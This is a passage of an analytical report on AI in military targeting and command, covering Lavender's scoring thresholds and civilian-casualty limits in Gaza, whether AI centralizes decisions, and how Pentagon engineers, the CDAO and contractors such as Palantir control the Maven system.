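| 70 | 25,500 (85%) | 0.5% | 11,350 | 36,850 | 30.8% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 adds 13,580 people to the list, and two-thirds of them aren't militants. The false-positive rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but each tenth of a point puts another 2,270 people on the list by mistake. At the lowest cut-off, an engineer could truthfully report that the model excludes 99.5 percent of non-militants, even though almost a third of the names on the commander's list would be wrong.

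Suppose staff had checked 400 names at a cut-off of 80 and found 39 mistakes. They would have reported roughly 90 percent accuracy, and an officer working at a cut-off of 70 a month later might still rely on that figure. Abraham does not mention a second check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while the military was using it.

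The original figure of 10 percent would be 3,700 of the 37,000 people, but even that is uncertain. If the real sample was 400 names, sampling error means the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people.

### How many civilians a strike could kill

The civilian-casualty limits are the best documented of the three decisions and the clearest case of control from the top. According to Kingsley, at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each attack. The Times verified the military orders in its report with officers who knew their content.

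Israeli protocols had four levels of civilian risk: none, up to five deaths, up to 10, and up to 20. The order made the highest level the standard. Officers needed a senior commander's approval only when a target was near a sensitive site such as a school or health facility, and Kingsley reports that commanders regularly gave it.

| Target and period | Civilians whom a strike could be expected to kill | Reported by |
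|---|---|---|
| Many strikes in earlier Gaza wars | None, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
| Lowest-ranking fighters, from October 7, 2023 | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| Junior suspects marked by Lavender, first weeks | Up to 15 or up to 20, depending on the source | Abraham |
| The same, after the first week | 5, then a higher number again | Abraham |
| Low-ranking militants posing no imminent threat, from November 2023 | Half the earlier limit | Kingsley |
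| A battalion commander, December 2, 2023 | More than 100 | +972 Magazine |
| A brigade commander, October 17, 2023 | About 300 | +972 Magazine |

The +972 figures come from anonymous officers and don't exactly match the Times's. A limit of 15, for example, isn't one of the four official levels. But both investigations reported that the limit for junior fighters rose sharply and later fell, and that the military occasionally accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one commander. Four officers told the Times that such strikes needed approval from senior generals or sometimes from political leaders.

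For comparison, an American general who helped run the air campaign against the Islamic State said he had to ask the head of US Central Command for special permission when a strike was expected to kill 15 civilians. The limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden.

The Israeli high command also briefly capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger each day. An order issued at 10:50 p.m. on October 8 set the cap at 500 for all strikes in Gaza combined. At 20 civilians per strike, officers would have reached it after 25 strikes. Military officials called the cap a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. The military removed the cap two days later. After that, the number of strikes depended on how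 many targets officers could find and approve.

A casualty limit only works if someone can count the people in the building. Officers often used a statistical model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. The model then applied the neighborhood's rate of departure to each building. Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and the phone data suggest that half the neighborhood has left. The model's estimate is 20, which is low enough for a mid-ranking officer to approve the strike. But if only a quarter of the residents have left and 15 relatives have moved in, the building holds 45 people, more than twice as many as the limit allows.

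There is some physical evidence for a system of this kind. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes it as seemingly operational data from systems that monitor people's movements and project civilian harm from attacks in particular areas. The discovery shows that the military had such data, but not how an officer used it in any particular strike.

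From November 2023, senior officers in the American Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but according to internal assessments, little or no action followed for at least several weeks. Eleven officers told the Times that post-strike reviews rarely included an attempt to count the civilians killed. Senior commanders could therefore set a limit of 20 without knowing how often strikes exceeded it.

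The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7. It said its methods complied with the law, and attributed the changes to the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. It did not answer the questions about the phone model. The military insisted that officers assessed each strike individually, which is compatible with a general limit of 20 because an officer can still refuse a strike under the limit. An officer whom Abraham calls A. said that in practice the limit worked as a permission, which officers could use without weighing a fighter's importance against the people around him.

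### Which powers each group held

Engineers held the power to modify. They chose or accepted the training examples and built the scoring, and Col. Yoav's lecture suggests that they had some say over the threshold, which is part of the power to configure. No account describes them ordering or stopping a strike. But if the only check on a junior target was whether he was a man, a wrong label in the training data could lead to a bombing without anyone noticing the error. In that case, the engineers' power to modify would have been much closer to the power to order.

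Intelligence officers seem to have held much of the day-to-day power to configure the systems. They said they chose whom to track and worked with lower cut-offs when targets ran out. They could also stop a strike by rejecting a name, although Abraham's sources describe pressure to approve names. Formally, they could not order strikes, because the military separates the people who identify targets from those who approve attacks. That separation may have been weaker in practice, since one of Abraham's sources claimed to have personally authorized the bombing of hundreds of homes.

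Senior commanders had the power to order strikes and chose how far down the ranks to delegate it. They also set the casualty limits and decided to make every fighter a target, and they could have stopped a whole class of strikes by reversing either decision. There is no sign that they could alter the model themselves, but they could have told their officers to ignore it. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reported that senior officers debated whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. An outside supplier could also have some power to stop the use of its technology, as Microsoft showed when it later withdrew services from an Israeli unit.

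If the military has described its procedures accurately, the engineers had far less influence than this, because an analyst would have caught a bad suggestion before it reached a commander. The officers who spoke to Abraham and the Times disagree with the military most about that check. They also disagree with each other, and at least eight told the Times that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Engineers may therefore have had considerable influence over strikes in one unit and very little in another that used the same tools.

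## Does AI move decisions up to central staffs?

AI makes it easier for a headquarters to see what its units see and to direct their weapons, but recent wars don't show decisions simply moving upward. Senior commanders have tended to keep control of priorities, rules and limits, while officers below them, or the weapons themselves, decide on individual attacks.

### How software could pull decisions upward

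The first argument that AI centralizes decisions is that it lets distant commanders see what local officers see. A general 500 miles from the fighting once knew only what units reported by radio, which was a good reason to let the officer on the spot decide. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes Maven's screens as sharing "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace." If the general sees the same truck on the same map at the same moment, that reason is weaker.

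Software also reduces the number of people needed to direct weapons. A force with 300 attack drones, each with its own pilot, needs sergeants, platoon leaders and company commanders to lead those pilots, and most of these people work near the front. If one operator can supervise 20 drones, 15 operators can run the whole fleet from the general's headquarters.

A general can use an autonomous weapon without persuading subordinates to carry out the order. An order to shell a village normally passes through brigade, battalion and company commanders, any of whom can question it, ask for it in writing, or claim that the guns have broken down. An uncrewed launcher fires if the order carries the right credentials.

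But those 15 operators couldn't approve every attack. If an operator's 20 drones reach their targets within the same five minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds, the operator needs ten minutes to review them all, so half the drones must wait or attack without approval. Headquarters could launch the fleet, recall it and set its limits, but the machines would make more of the individual decisions.

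The live picture is also incomplete. The Pentagon has worked since 2019 to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, an effort now called CJADC2. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide this work, and criticized restrictive data rules and duplicated projects.

### Generals on the radio

Senior leaders directed small fights long before AI. In Vietnam, American battalion and brigade commanders circled above firefights in helicopters and gave orders by radio to platoons on the ground. In May 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American cargo ship Mayaguez, a pilot reported that he might have seen Westerners on a fishing boat. The report reached President Gerald Ford in a White House meeting, and American aircraft did not sink the boat, which was carrying the ship's crew.

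Live video made such involvement easier. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a Predator drone followed a convoy that officers believed was carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. Commanders in Florida and Saudi Arabia watched the same video. The headquarters in Florida held off bombing the building he had entered, the drone fired at a vehicle outside instead, and Omar escaped. By participants' accounts, officers running the air war from Saudi Arabia didn't know who had ordered the shot.

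Distant leaders probably helped save the Mayaguez crew, but in Afghanistan they added confusion about who was in charge. Leaders can also watch an operation without directing it. During the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Barack Obama followed events from the White House while Admiral William McRaven ran the operation from Afghanistan.

Radio and video didn't give these leaders more time, so Ford could discuss one fishing boat but not 50. AI could ease that limit by scanning hundreds of feeds and alerting a general to the three that seem to need a decision. The general could then intervene across a whole war, but would depend on whoever set the alert thresholds.

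### Jamming and mission command

A headquarters can approve an attack only while its link to the weapon works. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts the link to headquarters for 70 of them before they find a target. If headquarters insists on approving every attack, it can use only 30. To use the others, it must give up the decision, either by letting a nearby crew decide over a shorter link or by letting the drones attack without human approval.

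Military doctrine also favors local decisions. Under mission command, the US Army's official approach, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them as much freedom as possible over how. The idea goes back to the 19th-century Prussian army. Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge so that a division can cross the river by noon, but finds the bridge destroyed. Because he knows the purpose of the order, he can seize a nearby ford without asking.

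Supporters of mission command argue that people on the ground notice things that cameras miss, and that officers who never make decisions don't learn how. But the doctrine does little on its own to prevent centralization, because a general watching a live feed can still radio orders directly to units in the field. It also suits autonomous weapons poorly, because a drone can stay inside its permitted area but may not recognize when its task no longer serves the division's plan.

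The number of drones may protect local control better than doctrine. The Army announced in December 2025 that it would spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 small drones for combat units, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). No headquarters could steer that many individually. The Army also has a warrant officer specialty in robotics, which lets experts stay in the field and teach other soldiers.

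### What recent wars show

The 2026 air campaign against Iran looks most like the centralized model, because headquarters staffs can plan long-range strikes from afar. Even there, the strikes came too fast for the top commander to review each one carefully. In Gaza, Israel's high command raised the limits on expected civilian deaths and at the same time let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that previously required a more senior officer.

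The war in Ukraine has created pressure both to centralize decisions and to leave them with front-line crews. Drones stream video to command posts, where officers direct small groups of infantry by radio, and some soldiers have complained that distant commanders use the video to micromanage them. But both armies jam radio links heavily, so they now fly some drones on fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect, and fit others with software that steers the drone in the last part of its flight. The cable runs only to a crew a few miles away, so that crew, not a distant headquarters, flies the drone.

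Russia has centralized in a different way. Marks (2026), in *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, told senators that a Russian drone unit called Rubicon buys its equipment centrally, develops its own tactics and trains its own operators. Citing open-source reports, he said the unit had helped Russia hunt artillery and supply hubs behind Ukrainian lines. Generals can centralize purchasing and training without choosing each target. Marks had a reason to praise the model, since he led the Pentagon's effort to organize autonomous warfare.

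### Twenty people against 2,000

The best-known evidence that AI lets a small staff do the work of a large one comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS concluded that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The assessment says the 2003 cell is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

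The two figures may not count the same thing. The 20 people worked inside a cell, but the 2,000 seem to include people who supported a cell from outside. Other organizations also supported the corps by training the computer-vision models and maintaining the software. If 180 outsiders supported the 20, the ratio would be 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

CSIS doesn't explain how the assessment measured performance. If it counted targets processed per hour, a fast staff would score well even if some of its targets were wrong. An exercise also can't reproduce the confusion of a real war, and sensors and networks improved in the two decades after 2003, so Maven may not account for the whole difference. A fairer test would put 20 people with Maven and a larger staff without it through the same exercise and measure their mistakes as well as their speed. CSIS adds that Maven has improved dramatically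 since the assessment.

Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't show that decisions will move upward. An army that once needed 2,000 people for one excellent targeting cell could use the savings to give each brigade its own. It could also keep one small cell at the top, and the software doesn't determine which it chooses.

### Smaller staffs and fewer readers

Most Western headquarters divide their staffs into numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and other work, a structure with roots in 19th-century European armies. Some reformers would replace much of this with a few officers supervising AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. The agents would draft orders, compare plans and track fuel and ammunition. A smaller headquarters would be easier to move and to hide from drones.

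Maven already has some of the parts. CSIS describes one tool that gives users AI assistants supplied with their organization's information, and another that uses a language model to help staff handle requests to share intelligence with allies. An anonymous official at the government's imagery agency told Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the gains multiply, targeting would be 50 times faster, but outsiders can't check the estimate.

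Fewer officers would then see each order. Suppose five officers read an order, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing that it relies on an outdated map. The chance that at least one notices is 83 percent. With two officers, it falls to 51 percent. But if all five read the same AI summary, they may all miss whatever it left out, so a large staff catches more errors only if its members use different sources.

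Software might do some of this checking more reliably than tired officers who assume that someone else has looked. It would be harder to replace officers' ability to resist an order they think is improper, which they can do by demanding it in writing, warning another headquarters or resigning. A commander with a staff of ten would need fewer accomplices to misuse a force than one with a staff of 500. Junior officers would also lose some of the staff work that teaches them how large operations fit together.

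### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

Marks led the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, when he testified. The group grew out of Replicator, a Biden-era program to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the whole Replicator portfolio had moved from the Defense Innovation Unit, which links the Pentagon with technology companies, to the new group under Special Operations Command.

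The group tests drones and autonomy software with the companies that make them. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). It works on "orchestration tools," software that coordinates many autonomous systems and could let a small staff direct a large fleet.

The group has answered to more than one superior. In June 2026, Hegseth put its missions and funding under a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary (Department of War, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). Its staff did not move. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, is chief executive of the portfolio office, according to MeriTalk. In October, the Pentagon said it was folding the group into a new Task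 Force Autonomous Warfare within Special Operations Command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*, citing Breaking Defense. It is unclear how much authority the portfolio manager will have over the group after the move.

Hegseth's memo gives the portfolio manager authority over swarming software, technical standards and drone budgets across most of the department, excluding the largest acquisition programs. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. But the authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces," so the manager can't order an attack.

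The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would combine those roles. Hegseth has said it would move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. He has also argued that expanding autonomous forces quickly requires a centralized command structure, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Both could be true if the command bought drones centrally and units decided how to use them. But if every unit used the same swarming software, the office controlling it could still limit what each unit could do.

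### The $54 billion request in Congress

The administration's fiscal 2027 request for the group is $53.6 billion, nearly 240 times what the group received the year before. Much of the money would go to drone work throughout the department. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it covered "all unmanned efforts," including procurement, training and sustainment. By Military Times' breakdown, $16.9 billion would go to buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defenses against enemy drones, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.3 billion to staff and institutional systems. The remaining $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, is for "collaborative autonomy," the category closest to software for directing swarms.

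| Funding for the group | Amount | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| Fiscal 2027 request, regular budget | $1 billion | Congress has not passed a final bill |
| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Congress has not passed a bill |
| House appropriators' bill | $1 billion | Awaiting agreement with the Senate |
| Senate appropriators' bill | An additional $3 billion | Awaiting agreement with the House |

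The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee, and the Senate figure comes from MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's fiscal 2026 funding.

Almost all the requested money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by simple majority. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Republicans control Congress only until January. The Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee said the full $350 billion defense package was "not going to happen" and suggested about $100 billion instead, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'*. The House budget resolution allows $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current conflicts. John Thune, the Senate majority leader,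 was unsure whether Republicans had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

Regular funding is unsettled too, and a stopgap law expires on December 11. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money. It noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them.

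The Pentagon could still find money elsewhere. In June, its technology chief, Emil Michael, raised the possibility of giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones, according to *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026). The new command also needs Congress. *Senators want new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that a Senate committee's defense policy bill would create a four-star command for robotic warfare. But the bill had not reached a floor vote by early November, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone. Without the command or most of the money, the central drone office could still set standards, but it would have far less to spend on the systems it wants the services to adopt.

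## How much control do the military's own software and data engineers hold?

The military's engineers can lock a commander out of the software, change what it displays and rewrite many of the tools built on it. They have no authority to order an attack, and on the largest platforms they need contractors for the deepest changes. The Pentagon has given its main AI office more of this work since 2025, but the office's funding and leadership are not fully settled.

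### What an administrator can do

An administrator is someone whose account can change how a system works for other users. In a well-run system, several people share the powers below.

| Action | Effect on a commander | Closest of the four powers |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or revoke accounts | Determines who can view, nominate or approve targets | Configure, stop |
| Connect or cut a data feed | Adds or removes a whole source of information | Configure, stop |
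| Choose a model | Changes what the software flags or how it summarizes reports | Configure |
| Push an update | Changes how the software behaves | Modify |
| Read the logs | Reveals who opened or approved each item, and how fast | None directly |
| Approve software for use | Lets a tool onto the network or keeps it off | Stop |

Even a routine permission change can affect how carefully people review strikes. Suppose 12 officers can approve targets and their headquarters handles 342 a day, the average in the Iran war. If each officer works one 12-hour shift a day, they have about 25 minutes per target. If an administrator suspends eight of the accounts, by mistake or on purpose, the remaining four have about eight minutes. More bad strikes may get through as a result, even though the administrator hasn't ordered anything.

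Licenses work the same way on a larger scale. Before October 2026, only certain Marine commands could use Maven, and only on the Pentagon's secret-level network. A new license lets all Marine commands, including the reserves, open accounts on any network they are cleared for, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Losing access to Maven therefore cuts an analyst off from more than losing access to one of the older systems did.

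Commanders often depend on engineers outside their own headquarters for data and networks. The Army Data Operations Center, which opened in April 2026 under Army Cyber Command, is meant to supply commanders with data that separate systems and security clearances had kept apart (Military Times, *Army debuts data operations center to serve as information hub*, 2026). The Army has since extended the center's initial six-month pilot by a year (Harper, *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*, 2026). Before the Iran war, the Army's network command also shifted digital services for its Middle East hub to another theater (Lawrence, *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*, 2026). This let staff in the war zone concentrate on the war, but it also meant that engineers in another region kept some of their systems running.

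Updates can also come from outside the operational chain of command. Taylor (2026) reports in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* that a Navy program office monitors the performance of ships' combat systems and sends software fixes to ships already on deployment. MeriTalk's *Army Pushes First ‘Jailbroken’ Defense Systems to CENTCOM* reports that in May 2026 the Army sent Central Command "a couple of patches" for software that connects radars, cameras and interceptors. The commanders of these ships and batteries probably can't read the code to check what a patch changed.

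Logs give engineers a different kind of influence because they show how commanders and their staffs work. At a June 2026 exercise, an Army Reserve team used data from command software to track which tools soldiers used and how quickly they responded, according to DVIDS's *Data Analysis for Decision Advantage*. An administrator who can both change the system and delete its logs could hide the change, so security teams try to give those powers to different people.

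### The authority to operate

Before most software can run on a military network, a senior official must grant it an authority to operate. Developers document the system and its protections, assessors test them, and the official decides whether the remaining security risk is acceptable. The official can refuse, attach conditions, or withdraw approval. Stanley has said that approvals can take up to 18 months and that the process is under review, according to ExecutiveGov.

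A slow approval can have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose a brigade on a nine-month deployment wants a tool that warns when civilians enter an area it plans to shell. If approval takes 18 months, the brigade will go home before it can use the tool.

The approval mainly covers security, so software can pass even if its model often mistakes vans for missile launchers. Someone else has to test for that error.

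Engineers can avoid much of the wait for approval by building inside a platform that already has it, which gives them a strong reason to build on Maven. Maven's authorizing official also has influence over every tool inside it, since withdrawing the platform's approval would shut them all down.

### The Chief Digital and AI Office

In December 2021, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of what became the Pentagon's main AI office, led by a chief digital and AI officer. It would combine the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service and the Chief Data Office, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021). The office started work in February 2022, and its chief reported directly to Hicks.

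When the Pentagon split Project Maven that year, the CDAO got the text-processing functions and the licenses, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency kept the imagery work. Because it held the licenses, the CDAO could decide how many people used the Maven Smart System.

In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office down a level by giving "authority, direction, and control" over it to the research and engineering office under Emil Michael, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. Some former officials worried that people would see the change as a demotion, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. But Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office had become more prominent, could move faster, and no longer had to maintain its own business staff. Michael's backing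 may well help the office get things done, but he can also overrule it.

Hegseth's later overhaul made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, overseeing six innovation organizations, including the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, former DIU head Mike Brown welcomed the change because the earlier growth had become "confusing." But in October 2026, a source said that DIU's new head would report directly to Hegseth (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*).

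The CDAO's work has moved closer to combat during these changes. Besides Maven, the office runs the department's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, and a shared data platform. Its timeline lists a project with Indo-Pacific Command to deploy the first AI targeting agents within a year.

### Feinberg's memo of March 9, 2026

Feinberg gave the CDAO its largest new responsibility in a memo that DefenseScoop obtained. He directed the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September 2026, which gives it a dedicated budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that status is about as permanent as a Pentagon program can get, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*.

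Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, was more ambivalent. She said the status would push the services to organize training and maintenance, but thought Maven had grown so fast partly because it had so little structure.

Feinberg also ordered the imagery agency to hand Maven's system administration, oversight and support to a program office inside the CDAO, within 30 days according to CSIS. Michael's office would take over as authorizing official for Maven and its cloud systems. One under secretary would then oversee the people who administer Maven, the money for its licenses and the official who approves it for use. Previously, the CDAO paid for the licenses while the imagery agency held the approval, so neither could run the whole system alone. Katrina Manson thought the imagery agency's own Maven program would stay as it was, though she planned to check.

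The memo's most ambitious idea was a possible single program manager for all of CJADC2, the effort to connect every service's sensors and weapons. Feinberg told Michael to draw up a plan assessing whether the department needed one. Maven could then move permanently into that manager's office. An earlier Pentagon plan would instead have merged Maven and another CDAO system into a new command-and-control office, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite*.

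A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a single manager would create badly needed accountability. The official also warned that if Palantir made Maven the platform everything else runs on, the company would be locked in for a decade. A single manager could set standards for every service, which could make the joint network work better but also make that office's mistakes harder for the services to avoid.

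By the end of September, only part of this had visibly happened.

| Feinberg's instruction | Public evidence by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make Maven a program of record | The budget request treats it as one, but the Pentagon had not confirmed the change was complete |
| Move administration to the CDAO | Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was running Maven from the CDAO by August, but the full handover was unconfirmed |
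| Move the authorizing role to Michael's office | Unconfirmed |
| Assess a single manager for CJADC2 | The Pentagon had not announced a manager |

In August, a Pentagon official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The official didn't say whether every combatant command could use the latest version. The Pentagon had also declined to discuss the handover from the imagery agency, citing operational security, so more may have happened in private.

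Feinberg could create a program office on his own authority, but he needed Congress to fund it for five years. Congress had not passed a full-year defense spending law for fiscal 2027 when the deadline arrived. An earlier Maven transition was also delayed, and in 2022 an official blamed Congress (Demarest 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

A single manager would also have to deal with the Air Force. Since October 2025, it has led the Joint Fires Network, a battle management platform that complements Maven, according to AFLCMC's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (2026).

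### Software factories

A software factory is a military unit that writes and deploys its own software. The Air Force's Kessel Run, which started in the Boston area in 2017, is the best known. One of its first tools helped planners at the air operations center in Qatar match refueling tankers with the aircraft that needed fuel, which they had been doing on a whiteboard. It later built software for planning wider air operations. Its engineers could change a tool after watching officers use it, whereas a change under a traditional contract might have required months of negotiation.

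Platform One, also in the Air Force, gives other developers shared tools and a library of software components that have already passed security checks. Reusing those components helps teams get an authority to operate sooner. It also makes many teams dependent on the library's maintainers, since a flaw in a popular component could spread to every tool that uses it.

The Army Software Factory opened in Austin, Texas, in 2021 and trains soldiers to build applications to solve problems that units bring to it. It belonged to Army Futures Command, which the Army merged with its training command in October 2025. It is unclear how much recent reorganizations have changed the staffing of the two Air Force units.

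Officers in the services' acquisition and modernization organizations oversee these software factories, which are therefore outside the operational chain of command. A combatant commander can ask Kessel Run for a new feature but may have to compete with other users for its engineers. If those engineers refused to fix a planning tool, the commander could plan on a whiteboard instead, though more slowly. Congress may not have a clear picture of this work. One amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1* would require a report on the department's efforts to develop and scale software.

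### Thirty-three tools in two weeks

US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops, cargo and wounded soldiers around the world, shows how engineers can change a headquarters from the inside. When the Iran war began, its leaders moved data scientists and engineers from another building, where they had received requests by email, onto the operations floor beside the officers directing those movements. The specialists produced about 33 applications in two weeks, Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent (*Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 2026).

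Officers brought problems to the engineers, who had 24 hours to build the first version of a tool and then revised it as users responded. One tool read incoming State Department cables and summarized those that might affect Transcom, such as messages about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Another took about 15 seconds to summarize the last 24 hours of movements for the commander, General Randall Reed. Samuelson said that job used to occupy four or five people for hours.

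Transcom's engineers also built data feeds that appeared on a dashboard used by the commander of Central Command, according to The Vanguard USA, which relayed the interview. About half of the 33 tools were still in use months later. That is a good result for prototypes built in a day, but Samuelson ran the effort and had reason to praise it, and nobody outside the command has verified the count or the time savings.

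The morning summary could give an engineer more influence than the job title suggests. Suppose 200 cables arrive overnight and the tool selects 12. If its instructions prioritize cables about base access and omit port strikes, General Reed could plan a shipment through a port that is about to close. A staff officer reading all 200 might make the same mistake, but the tool would repeat it every morning until someone noticed. Reed still decides where the aircraft go, and the engineers worked on problems that his staff had chosen.

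The engineers could probably build 33 tools quickly in part because Palantir had already built Maven, the platform where they deployed everything. Samuelson said little else on the market could do the same job.

### Money, turnover and contractors

Judging by its budget for command software, the CDAO appears to be gaining power. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on the program in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. It requested more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027 and expects to ask for over $1.9 billion a year through 2031, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026).

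More than $1.5 billion of the fiscal 2027 request would expand access to Maven. The program pays for licenses, cloud computing, engineers who connect new data, and outside companies that build applications. An office with $2 billion has a lot of influence if it can choose among suppliers, but if most of the money has to go to one platform, its main choice is how many accounts to buy. A stopgap law generally keeps spending near the previous year's level, so until Congress passes a full budget, the program may have to operate on something closer to $240 million.

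Maven's growth also makes the CDAO's strongest threat, shutting the platform down, less credible. The number of users roughly doubled during 2026, and about 5,500 Marines used Maven in a single month last summer. Shutting it down would have been easier when it had a few thousand users. An administrator can easily suspend one account, but switching off the whole platform during a war would now probably provoke an immediate order to restore it.

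Stanley is the fourth permanent head of the CDAO since 2022, after Craig Martell, Radha Plumb and Doug Matty. An office whose chief changes about once a year will struggle to pursue its own agenda against a service or a large contractor. Politico also reported in April 2025 that nearly all of the Defense Digital Service's staff were resigning. But turnover can give the engineers who stay more influence. If only two people remember how 179 data feeds fit together, a new boss will find it hard to overrule or replace them.

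Contractors often supply institutional memory because they don't rotate to a new post every few years, and they can hold administrator jobs. Kessel Run learned its methods from a commercial software company, Pivotal. Palantir's rights in Maven's code also limit what government engineers can rewrite.

The military's engineers have more freedom with models. Stanley told a conference in September that his office develops algorithms and distributes them, according to Harper. But James Mazol, another official at the event, said the department cannot use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data and is short of secure computing power. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund its own data centers, which contractors would operate. Until it has enough of them, its engineers may have to wait for computing power to retrain a targeting model, even if they know how to do it.

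An exercise could measure how far this dependence goes. The CDAO would run Maven for 30 days without help from Palantir's engineers, and in that time would have to fix a security flaw, connect a new sensor and replace a faulty model. If its staff could do all three, the government could modify the system as well as configure it. If they could only connect the sensor, the CDAO would be administering a system it could not repair.

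## What control do Palantir, Anduril and other contractors keep over systems they build?

According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Palantir owns the platform behind the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the US military and its allies, although public money paid for the system's development. A contractor in that position usually keeps the power to modify the system after soldiers start using it, and may also be able to stop it or configure parts of it. No contractor has the authority to order an attack.

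### What Palantir's platform and Lattice do

Palantir's Foundry software collects records from many databases and organizes them around things users recognize, such as vehicles, units and bases. Palantir calls this data model an ontology. If a radar contact, a drone image and an intercepted call all concern the same truck, staff see one truck with three pieces of evidence attached, instead of separate entries in three systems.

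Lattice, from the weapons maker Anduril, is used closer to the fighting. Army Recognition describes it as connecting sensors, computers, command software and weapons. A Pentagon-led counter-drone task force plans to use it as the backbone of its command system, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Anduril also sells drones and sensors, so some of its products compete with other companies' products that Lattice has to connect.

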